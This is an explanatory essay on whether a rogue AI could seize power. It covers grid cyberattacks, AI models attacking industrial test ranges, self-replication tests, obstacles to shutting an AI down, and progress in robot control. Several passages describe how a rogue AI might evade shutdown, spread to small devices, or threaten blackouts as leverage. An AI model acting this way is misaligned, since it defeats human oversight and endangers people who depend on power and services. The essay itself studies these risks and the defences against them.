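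The farms kept generating electricity, but the company that distributes their power lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. The large plant kept heating the homes of almost half a million customers. The attackers had been inside its network for a long time and could move around it freely, but security software blocked their destructive program when they tried to start it. This is mixed evidence on Schmidt's question about whether people would notice, because the software stopped the attack, but the intruders had gone unnoticed, or at least had not been expelled, while they explored the network.

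The attackers did better at a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the attack there shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly enough to limit the damage to a short outage, and the heat supply continued. Investigators then needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it. The staff could evidently restart the turbine without knowing what had stopped it, but a repeat would have been hard to rule out until someone found the cause.

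Iran-backed hackers breached a British power plant's systems in July 2026 and the plant shut down for four days, according to a Telegraph report summarized in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (Irish Times, 2026) describes the plant as a small-scale generator, and *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (Ynet, 2026) adds that officials saw no threat to the wider grid. The public still does not know what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached.

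None of these attacks left a large number of people without power for even a day, and the first is still the worst for customers. This is some evidence that grids are harder to bring down than the growth in connected equipment would suggest, but the evidence is limited because the sample is tiny and governments have reasons to hold back. CCDCOE thinks the Ukrainian attack was most likely a test. A state that could black out a rival's capital may prefer to save that ability for a war, while a rogue AI might not be as cautious.

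### How a large blackout spreads and ends

On April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the worst recent European blackout. Spain's prime minister said that the country lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, around 60 percent of what it was using, in five seconds. Investigators for the Spanish government found no sign of a cyberattack. They and a panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the collapse began when voltage rose too high in parts of the system. Generators disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further for those that remained.

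Nobody had enough time to intervene, and a faster or smarter operator would not have had much more. Once a disturbance is large enough, the grid's protection systems automatically disconnect more equipment and the outage spreads, so a person or program can cause a blackout without controlling most of the equipment that fails.

Recovery took much longer and needed many people. Operators started hydroelectric stations that can run without outside power, drew electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnected one area after another while keeping supply and demand balanced in each. The transmission grid was back after about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The operators had legal authority, good knowledge of their systems, cooperative neighbors and mostly undamaged equipment. Sabotage could damage that equipment, and recovery would then have to wait for repairs or replacements.

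The Iberian blackout is mixed evidence on whether disrupting electricity grids could help an AI take over. It showed that two modern countries can lose their electricity within seconds, but both had it back by the next morning, and neither came close to surrendering.

### What AI models have done in tests

Government-backed hackers have had the skills to attack electricity grids since 2015. These attacks take more than ordinary hacking, because power stations and substations run on operational technology (OT), the specialized computers that control equipment such as turbines and valves. AISI built its Cooling Tower range to test whether AI models could carry out such attacks too.

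Help Net Security describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI warned at the time that this revealed little about how the model would handle industrial computers, because it had got stuck in the parts of the range that contain ordinary ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. AISI points out that the improvement came from further work on an existing model and did not require a new release.

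Three successes in ten attempts is a low rate, but an intruder who can keep trying needs only one. The range's omissions raise more serious doubts. Like The Last Ones, it was small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to the network. In effect, the simulation ends at the point where staff at the smaller Polish plant began to respond. It also represents one industrial site, while a grid has thousands. The Astra models later succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy, but this does not fill the gap because that range, despite its name, imitates a research company's network.

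In October, Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American government contractor, followed with a test of AI agents on real machinery in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The result is strong evidence that AI can deal with more than office computers, although it comes from a laboratory test by a company that sells security services.

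Another security company, Frenos, asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems without carrying them out. Three of them produced a workable plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 percent. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36 percent, and the best American one in 5 percent.

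Such a wide spread in scores among supposedly comparable models is odd. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones lacked the skill or refused to help. It also gave the models information about their targets that a real intruder would have to collect. But it used fairly simple supporting software, and its technical chief thinks better software would have raised the scores.

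People have also used AI in real attacks. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-written script in a series of attacks on American water systems. In some towns the attackers altered the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Security specialists told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise such break-ins take. Previously, an attacker might have had to buy a specialized industrial device or study its manuals at length to learn what to do with it.

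### Why running a grid is harder than stopping it

One large disturbance is enough to cause an outage, but whoever runs a grid has to prevent such disturbances continuously. Software already does part of this work, including most of the second-by-second balancing, so the calculations would not be the obstacle for an intruder who wanted to keep the power on. AI has reduced the other difficulties, some much more than others.

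AI has most weakened the protection that grids got from the variety of their equipment. A national grid contains devices from many manufacturers and several decades, and knowing one type does not help much with the next. Few people had the patience to learn them all, but a model that can read every manual and find its way around an unfamiliar system in minutes has much less trouble. The equipment is also delicate. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt service. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the power to stay on while they learn how the system works, though not for someone who wants an outage.

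The staff are a harder obstacle. In Ukraine they went to the substations and worked the equipment by hand, which no intruder on a network could stop. An AI that seized a control room's computers would have control only until the operators disconnected them. It is uncertain how well manual operation would work for a whole country. The Ukrainian companies were restoring power to a few hundred thousand customers, and the work needs enough people who know the sites. Electricity companies that cut those jobs because software makes them seem unnecessary would lose a real protection.

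Running a grid also takes physical work. Storms bring down lines, parts wear out and fuel has to be delivered, and access to a control system isn't enough to replace a broken insulator. Human crews do the repairs now, though robots may be able to repair power lines later. If the crews stopped working, the grid would deteriorate even with software that made no mistakes.

An AI could avoid all these difficulties if the operators worked for it, or if the owners had put it in charge, as Karnofsky expects people to do in much of the economy. An electricity company that let an AI run its control room would give it the access that intruders struggle to get, along with the cooperation of the crews. The company could still revoke that access, as long as it had kept staff who could run the grid without the AI.

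A rogue AI might also threaten to cause outages to make people obey it, much as criminal gangs lock a hospital's files and demand money. It would only need to be able to disrupt the grid, not control it. But the threat would fail if operators could remove it by disconnecting equipment, which the Ukrainian and Polish cases suggest they can do fairly quickly. Each outage would also give investigators evidence to study, and could cut power to the AI's own computers, although some data centers have backup power.

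### Rules, exercises and inverters

The European Union adopted common cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity in 2024, adding to a broader law on essential services. Since 2017 it has also required national grid operators to have plans for restoring power after a collapse. North America has had mandatory security standards for its main power stations and transmission lines for more than fifteen years, but they mostly do not cover local distribution, where the new devices are.

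Efforts to tighten American rules have gone slowly. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water companies adopt basic security measures, but withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups sued. Recent federal cuts have also reduced the help available to local services, a researcher at the security company Qualys told Sabin. In the autumn of 2026 the White House, AI companies and security organizations all started programs to provide cheaper help. Many operators are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading a system can interrupt service, so the NCSC's advice to update within hours is particularly hard for them to follow.

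Defenders can practice on real machinery. Computer Weekly reports that in 2026 Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by the NATO-affiliated center in Estonia, included a working power generation system with real industrial controls. Sixteen teams had to protect it under live attack. Unlike Cooling Tower, exercises like this include people defending the system.

The most heated argument is about inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current of the grid. Many connect to the internet so that the owner or manufacturer can monitor and update them, and Chinese companies make most of the world's supply. Reuters reported in May 2025 that US officials were reassessing the risk after experts had found undocumented communication equipment in some Chinese inverters. Its two anonymous sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many inverters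 were involved, and China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a smear. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, leading to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. If that report is right, inverters have already been shut down remotely from another country, apparently for commercial reasons.

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted to bar Chinese suppliers from remote access to solar, wind and battery installations, except smaller ones. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict equipment from high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including energy. European manufacturers have lobbied for restrictions and would profit from them, so their warnings need careful scrutiny, but they may still be right.

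The dispute is about which governments and companies to trust, but a rogue AI could also misuse inverters from a trusted European company if it gained control of that company's systems. Replacing Chinese devices would therefore help only in part. Limiting what anyone can change remotely on any inverter would guard against both untrustworthy manufacturers and intruders, but grid operators increasingly need remote control themselves. On sunny afternoons with low demand, they have to turn down some solar panels to keep the grid balanced.

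## Switching the AI off

Every AI needs electricity, so it stops if somebody cuts the power to all the computers it runs on. Schmidt relied on this when he said that people would turn a dangerous AI off, and it is still true. But first someone has to notice what the AI is doing and find those computers. Someone also needs the authority to shut them down, and the harm from doing so has to be small enough that they go through with it.

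Around 2015, switching off an AI system was fairly easy. The most advanced systems were mostly research programs on their developers' own computers, and few people outside the laboratory would have missed them. Regulators now treat a failed shutdown as a real possibility. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

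### Where the computers are

The largest AI data centers are now too big to run in secret for long, which makes switching an AI off more practical in one respect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, finds large AI data centers using satellite images and public permits. In late November 2026 its map covered 99 of them, which could together draw about 20 gigawatts, including power for cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, needs more than a gigawatt for its computing equipment alone, about as much as a city the size of San Diego.

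Ownership has become more concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In principle, five chief executives could switch off most of it. The United States has more of the large sites than any other country, so its government has legal power over many of them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

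In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites then on its map held only 44 percent of global AI computing power. The missing sites matter less than they may seem to, because their owners know where the chips are and a government could ask them.

It matters more that a single company's models run in many places. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, a competitor. Stopping one of their models everywhere would require contacting several companies. However, the developer and the building's owner can each stop the machines, so if one hesitates or has lost access, the other may still be able to act.

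Many of the world's AI chips are not in the hands of the leading developers. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the five developers it tracks add up to about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of computing power). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a world total of roughly 15 million around the same time. An AI that escaped its developer's data centers would find plenty of other suitable computers, though it would have to pay for them or break into them.

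Some data centers also generate their own electricity. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers estimate the size of a site partly from permits for natural gas turbines. An electricity company cannot stop the computers at a site with its own turbines by cutting off the power. The site's staff can still turn off both the turbines and the computers, so on-site generation is a serious obstacle to switching the AI off only if the staff are absent, unwilling or locked out of the controls. Even then, the turbines need fuel to keep running.

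### Copies that nobody can recall

As Karnofsky pointed out, running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A few copies of a frontier model could therefore run almost anywhere with decent servers.

Already, no single company or government can turn off every copy of a published open-weight model, because thousands of people may have copies on their own machines. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments work to better protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Good protection makes it possible to switch off a closed model, because a model whose weights have never left a guarded building can be stopped there, but it doesn't help with models that are already published.

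Models may also be able to spread without human help. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found only two earlier studies that met its criteria. Those studies covered models up to mid-2025, and their results conflicted.

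The newer result is more relevant because it used newer models, but removing security steps makes the task easier, and copying a program to a machine is only useful if the owner doesn't delete it. Anthropic warns that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart televisions and ovens (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). The company said in a statement that a program like that "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

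A model small enough to run on a television would also be much weaker than data center models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Running the several hundred million copies that Karnofsky describes would require large data centers, which are the easiest computers for people to find and turn off. An AI could make itself harder to eradicate by spreading across small machines, but it would then have only the computing power it could gather from them.

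This trade-off is probably the best remaining argument for Schmidt's position. The argument weakens as developers learn to fit more ability into smaller models. The short gap AISI measured between open and closed models suggests abilities that only frontier models have this year may be freely available next year, although the best open models still need powerful hardware.

### Noticing in time and giving the order

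*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The advisers had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind it. To the victim, an attack by a rogue AI could look very much like one by a foreign government using AI, and shutting down American data centers would be a strange response to a foreign government's attack. The recent rise in AI-assisted attacks by criminals and hostile states makes the two harder to tell apart.

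There is some evidence that people would notice. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading defenses, and in the incidents of summer 2026, the companies and AISI found out that their agents had reached real systems. But the public only knows about incidents that somebody noticed, so they are weak evidence of how often incidents go unnoticed.

A company can easily order its own AI switched off, but it is unclear who could give that order across an industry or a border. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let humanity halt AI development on demand, and treats them as something people still have to build. A worldwide halt is a bigger undertaking than stopping one rogue system, but a rogue system with copies in several countries would raise many of the same legal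 problems.

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such incidents, describes a short, urgent period in which a highly capable AI has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. After that, it may have backups in many places. If he is right, switching the AI off works best early, when officials have the least evidence that they need to. He also thinks no country could manage a widely spread incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

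### When stopping the AI does harm

Even if officials have found the machines and have the authority to switch them off, they may not want to. Organizations usually come to depend on AI gradually. A hospital, for example, might start using a model to schedule operations while its clerks check the results. After a year of good results it has fewer clerks, and after five years nobody remembers how to do the job by hand. The hospital can still switch the model off just as easily, but it would then have to cancel operations. A bank that uses AI to approve payments would face a similar problem, as would an army that uses it to direct air defenses, which could hardly turn it off in the middle of a war.

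People have adopted AI quickly enough to make this a practical concern. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems by February. In some countries more than half the population used AI, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably still below 10 percent. Most users would only be inconvenienced if their chatbot stopped working, so the number of users overstates how much society depends on AI. A better measure would be the number of hospitals or banks that could no longer manage without it.

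Dependence on an AI can delay a shutdown even when the switch works perfectly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose officials believe there is a 20 percent chance that an AI has gone rogue, and that a rogue AI would do $100 billion of damage if left running. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a shutdown that costs $5 billion is well worth it. But if half the economic activity in the country relies on the AI and a shutdown costs $50 billion, they should wait until they are at least 50 percent sure. The delay gives the AI more time to spread, even if it does nothing to resist the shutdown and doesn't know that anyone is considering one.

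Shutting down whole data centers would affect more than the rogue AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta use their chips for products such as advertising and recommendations as well as for training models, and that Google also rents computing power to other businesses. Stopping one model and leaving the rest running would be far less disruptive, as long as customers could switch to a competitor's. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

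Gruetzemacher treats dependence on AI as a way of losing control in its own right. In what he calls "slow capture", people come to rely on AI in one important sector after another, while their own skills decline and oversight weakens over years. This can happen without any AI rebelling. By the end, people are still able to turn the computers off, but they depend on them too heavily to do so.

### RAND's last resorts

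If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, cutting power to one building would not stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the United States might then take by itself, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed that the AI was an imminent, catastrophic threat, which would justify measures that are normally unthinkable.

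The most drastic option was to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer concluded that this might not be viable. Nobody can predict how much equipment would fail, since ordinary buildings give some protection, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

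He then considered shutting down the global internet. It has few, if any, central points of failure, and he judged that it would be impossible to physically disconnect all of it quickly enough to help. A partial shutdown might slow the AI's spread, but a capable AI might find other routes. The shutdown would also leave the AI running on the machines it already had, and people would have to coordinate the cleanup without the internet.

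The third option was to release other AI programs, either to hunt down and delete the rogue AI or to compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thought this more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A hunting program might have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices. But people might also be unable to control a program that was free enough to win.

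Vermeer concluded overall that existing tools may offer no effective solution, so it is important to prevent such a situation and to plan with other countries beforehand. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers, and assumed that the AI had spread or was about to, so his finding does not refute Schmidt. He notes that where officials can identify specific targets, local measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. His study mainly shows how poor the alternatives become once the early chances to shut the AI down have passed.

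### Circuit breakers and rehearsals

Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, partly because he considers a wider range of emergencies and what people could build before one happens. He separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He argues that only the costly cases call for an emergency plan, and that the impossible ones should be dealt with by changing the world's equipment in advance, so that regaining control becomes possible, though still extremely costly.

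Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to each other too fast for people to follow. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. Circuit breakers for AI could likewise stop a system or cut its connections, and they should disconnect it by default if they themselves fail. He believes that companies and governments could install these now with fairly little political difficulty.

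An AI that is actively working against people is a harder problem, because it may adapt to whatever they do. For this case he proposes a series of deliberate, escalating steps. The first would isolate particular systems. In later steps, governments would shut down groups of data centers and parts of the network, and in the last they would turn off power and industrial production. He expects the last step to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he reserves it for cases where the alternative is the end of human control. Even if these steps contain the AI, it may start up again when people reconnect the machines, so they would have to remove it first. Every extra day without power or networks would add to the harm.

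He acknowledges that his framework leaves out how to detect a rogue AI and confirm that it is one. It also says little about how countries would work together. These are large omissions, because a ladder of responses is not much use to officials who don't know whether they are under attack.

The most practical part of his proposal would reduce the cost of a shutdown. If a country has stocks of food and medicine, spare power equipment and institutions that can function without AI, its leaders can order a shutdown without causing a second disaster, and they are more likely to order it in time. In the calculation above, fallback systems that cut the cost from $50 billion to $5 billion would let officials act when they were 5 percent sure instead of 50 percent. Gruetzemacher also wants large power stations to keep a physical emergency shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network. Lee proposed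 something similar in 2023.

Much of this is ordinary emergency planning. Many hospitals already have paper procedures for computer failures, and they could practice running without AI in the same way. A rehearsal would show which tasks staff can still do and for how long, so it would be more informative than RAND's exercise, in which people only discussed a shutdown.

Fallbacks cost money every year and seem to achieve nothing until there is an emergency. A bank that keeps enough trained staff to work without AI will have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and may be pressed to cut those staff. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should treat resilience as part of competing in AI rather than as a distraction from it. That may persuade governments, which have to deal with the consequences when many companies fail at once. A single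 company has less reason to pay for fallbacks, so regulators would probably have to require them and check that they work.

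## Robots that can do manual work

A hospital can practice working without AI because its staff can do the manual work themselves. Lee's 2023 case against a takeover relied partly on the lack of robots that could replace such workers. Since then, the software that controls robots has improved very quickly, but robot hands and batteries have improved much more slowly.

### The robots of 2015

The best public test of robots in 2015 was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which held its final in Pomona, California, that June. DARPA had started the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when radiation kept workers away from equipment they needed to operate by hand. Twenty-three teams brought robots to a mock disaster site. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, get past rubble and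 climb a few stairs.

DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean university KAIST, won the $2 million first prize by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Only two other robots completed them all. An ordinary person could probably have done the course in ten minutes. Many robots fell, some while opening the door, and only one, Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, got up without help. Hubo reduced its risk of falling by kneeling and rolling on wheels whenever it didn't need to walk.

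The robots also relied on human operators, who sat out of sight of the course and worked from the robots' camera images. Typically an operator would mark the valve in a picture, and software would calculate how to move the arm there. DARPA weakened the connection for parts of the course so that the robots would have to do more by themselves, but they still needed people to interpret what was in front of them. Anyone who hijacked one of these machines would have needed a team of trained operators to use it, because no AI of the time could do the operators' job.

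### From camera images to movement

Factory robots were far more reliable than the machines in Pomona because their task was much easier. An engineer programs a series of positions, and the arm repeats them all day to within a fraction of a millimeter. The arm doesn't need to see the parts as long as each one arrives in the same place. If a bracket is two centimeters too far to the left, the gripper misses it. Factories therefore spend a lot on trays and clamps that hold parts in position, and an engineer has to write a new program to give the arm a different job.

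A robot foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on many tasks and used to control robots, takes the place of that fixed program. The most common design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model receives the latest camera images, the current angles of the robot's joints, and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bracket in the left tray".
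2. It divides the images into small patches, and converts the patches, the words and the joint angles into lists of numbers.
3. Many layers of calculation combine these lists. Most VLAs start out as models trained on pictures and text from the web, so they already associate the word "bracket" with patches that show one.
4. The model produces a short run of movements, often covering about a second, with a series of target positions for every joint and for the hand.
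5. Conventional control software drives the motors toward those targets, making corrections many times a second. The cameras then supply new images, and the cycle starts again.

A misplaced part no longer makes the robot fail, because the robot repeatedly takes a new image and chooses its next movements from it. If a bracket slips, the next image shows its new position and the robot adjusts.

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a person remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. In the simplest version, they adjust the network to minimize the average squared difference between the movement the model predicts at each moment and the movement the person made.

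That rule has a well-known flaw. If half of the demonstrations reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight through the cup. Many newer models therefore learn the range of movements people made and produce one of them.

Recordings like these are scarce because somebody has to produce robot demonstrations one at a time, whereas language models learned from text that people had already written. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that a robot's mistakes do more harm than a failed attempt at a math problem, which breaks nothing. Google once tried to collect data by having a large group of robot arms practice around the clock, and later closed the project.

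A VLA handles only about a second at a time, so longer jobs need a plan. Many humanoid robots therefore use one model to work out the steps and a VLA to turn each step into motor commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). In the version Google DeepMind (2025) described, the planning model gave instructions in ordinary language, estimated its own progress, and could use Google Search.

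A robot's skill can now be stored in a trained model and copied, which matters more for the takeover question than any single test result. A company that trains a better model can send it to every compatible robot it has sold, whereas an engineer who reprograms a factory arm improves only that arm. The robots don't have to be identical. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that a version of its model small enough to run on the robot itself could adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. The drawback is that nobody can predict exactly what a trained model will do in a new situation, while a factory arm's program lists every movement in advance.

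### Trials in factories and laboratories

Google DeepMind released its newest VLA on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable so far. In one test, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time.

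*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技), gives these details and points out that Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. The speed matters because the robot failed in 4 percent of attempts. If a line needs one bracket a minute, that failure rate means a mistake about every 25 minutes, and somebody has to be close enough to fix it. Specialized machines could already pick parts out of bins in 2015. The advance is that a general-purpose robot did it, using a model that can also do other things.

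Its success at those other tasks varies widely. Google DeepMind published success rates by task for the previous version, released in July, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected them. An Apollo robot with a many-fingered hand succeeded in 92 percent of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent at screwing one in, 44 percent at tying a trash bag and 32 percent at using a dustpan. With a different hand, it picked objects up from a shelf in 76 percent of attempts and from the floor in 46 percent. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots slow and clumsy at the most delicate jobs.

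The company reports that version 2.5 did better on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over an earlier baseline, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. These are big gains for one release, but a robot that doubled its score on the light bulb task would still fail more than a quarter of the time, and repair robots that unreliable would create a lot of extra work.

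### Language models at the controls

Until this year, most roboticists assumed that a robot would need a model trained specifically on robot data. Anthropic found some support for this when it connected general-purpose language models to various robots. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a trained controller. But newer models were clearly better than older ones.

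OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes the following week and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good. This was a single demonstration by the company that made the model, but more systematic tests followed.

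XDOF, a company that builds equipment for robotics research, tested AI models on real two-armed robots. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) describes the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It has 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times, and people check the recordings for failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

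In November the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested language models on a whole simulated humanoid. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes how each model controlled a virtual copy of the Unitree G1, a Chinese robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, the model had five practice rounds and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

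GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Forty of those 61 successes came from four tasks at which it never failed: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking to a goal, which every model did in every episode. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. Results were worst for housework. Across 90 episodes, the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

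Simulation makes the test easier in some ways, since a virtual robot never overheats or wears out a finger. It may make the test harder in others, because simulators imitate cloth poorly. The leading models score higher on real robot arms, though the tasks are different. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's separate arm test, which already needs harder tasks.

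Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks and finds the same sudden improvement. On the five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations and so benefits from interest in them, but it also reports that the robots are still slow, the best systems are the most expensive, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

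A reader of Inference Magazine had predicted something like this. The magazine argued that even a superintelligent AI would need years of physical research to produce good robots. The reader replied that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do the same. It would not have to invent a new robot or train a special model, and it could use any robot that a person can operate remotely.

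The autumn's results suggest that the reader was largely right about the software. A rogue AI based on a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would be fairly skilled at operating any robot whose controls it could reach. But it would probably be running in a data center some distance from the robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, notes that language models take a long time between commands, partly because they are slow to work out what to do and partly because the internet adds delay. The delay matters little when a robot is stacking boxes, but a robot that has started to fall has to correct itself before the next command would arrive. People can also cut the connection, which would end the AI's control unless a smaller model on the robot took over.

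### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In autumn 2025, he wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that it was "pure fantasy thinking" to expect robots to match human manual skill within decades.

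He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data has worked very well for speech, images and text. But in each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognition, for example, borrowed methods from the telephone industry, which had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, and there is no standard way to record, store or replay it. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were instead training robots on videos of people working, which do not show how hard a person is squeezing.

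People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

The experiment supports both sides, because she did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, so she was much better off than a robot that learns from video. But a machine that takes 28 seconds instead of seven and can work all night may be worth having. When one of Brooks's readers made a similar point, Brooks replied that he was claiming robots trained on video would not learn the tasks at all, not that they would be slow.

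Holson has since provided the best evidence against that claim, although he works with Brooks at Robust.AI and Brooks had cited him in support of it. Holson had proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. He chose several because he thought they would require robots to sense force. But the company Physical Intelligence taught robots to put a key in a lock and to spread peanut butter using cameras alone, simply by adding demonstrations. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators".

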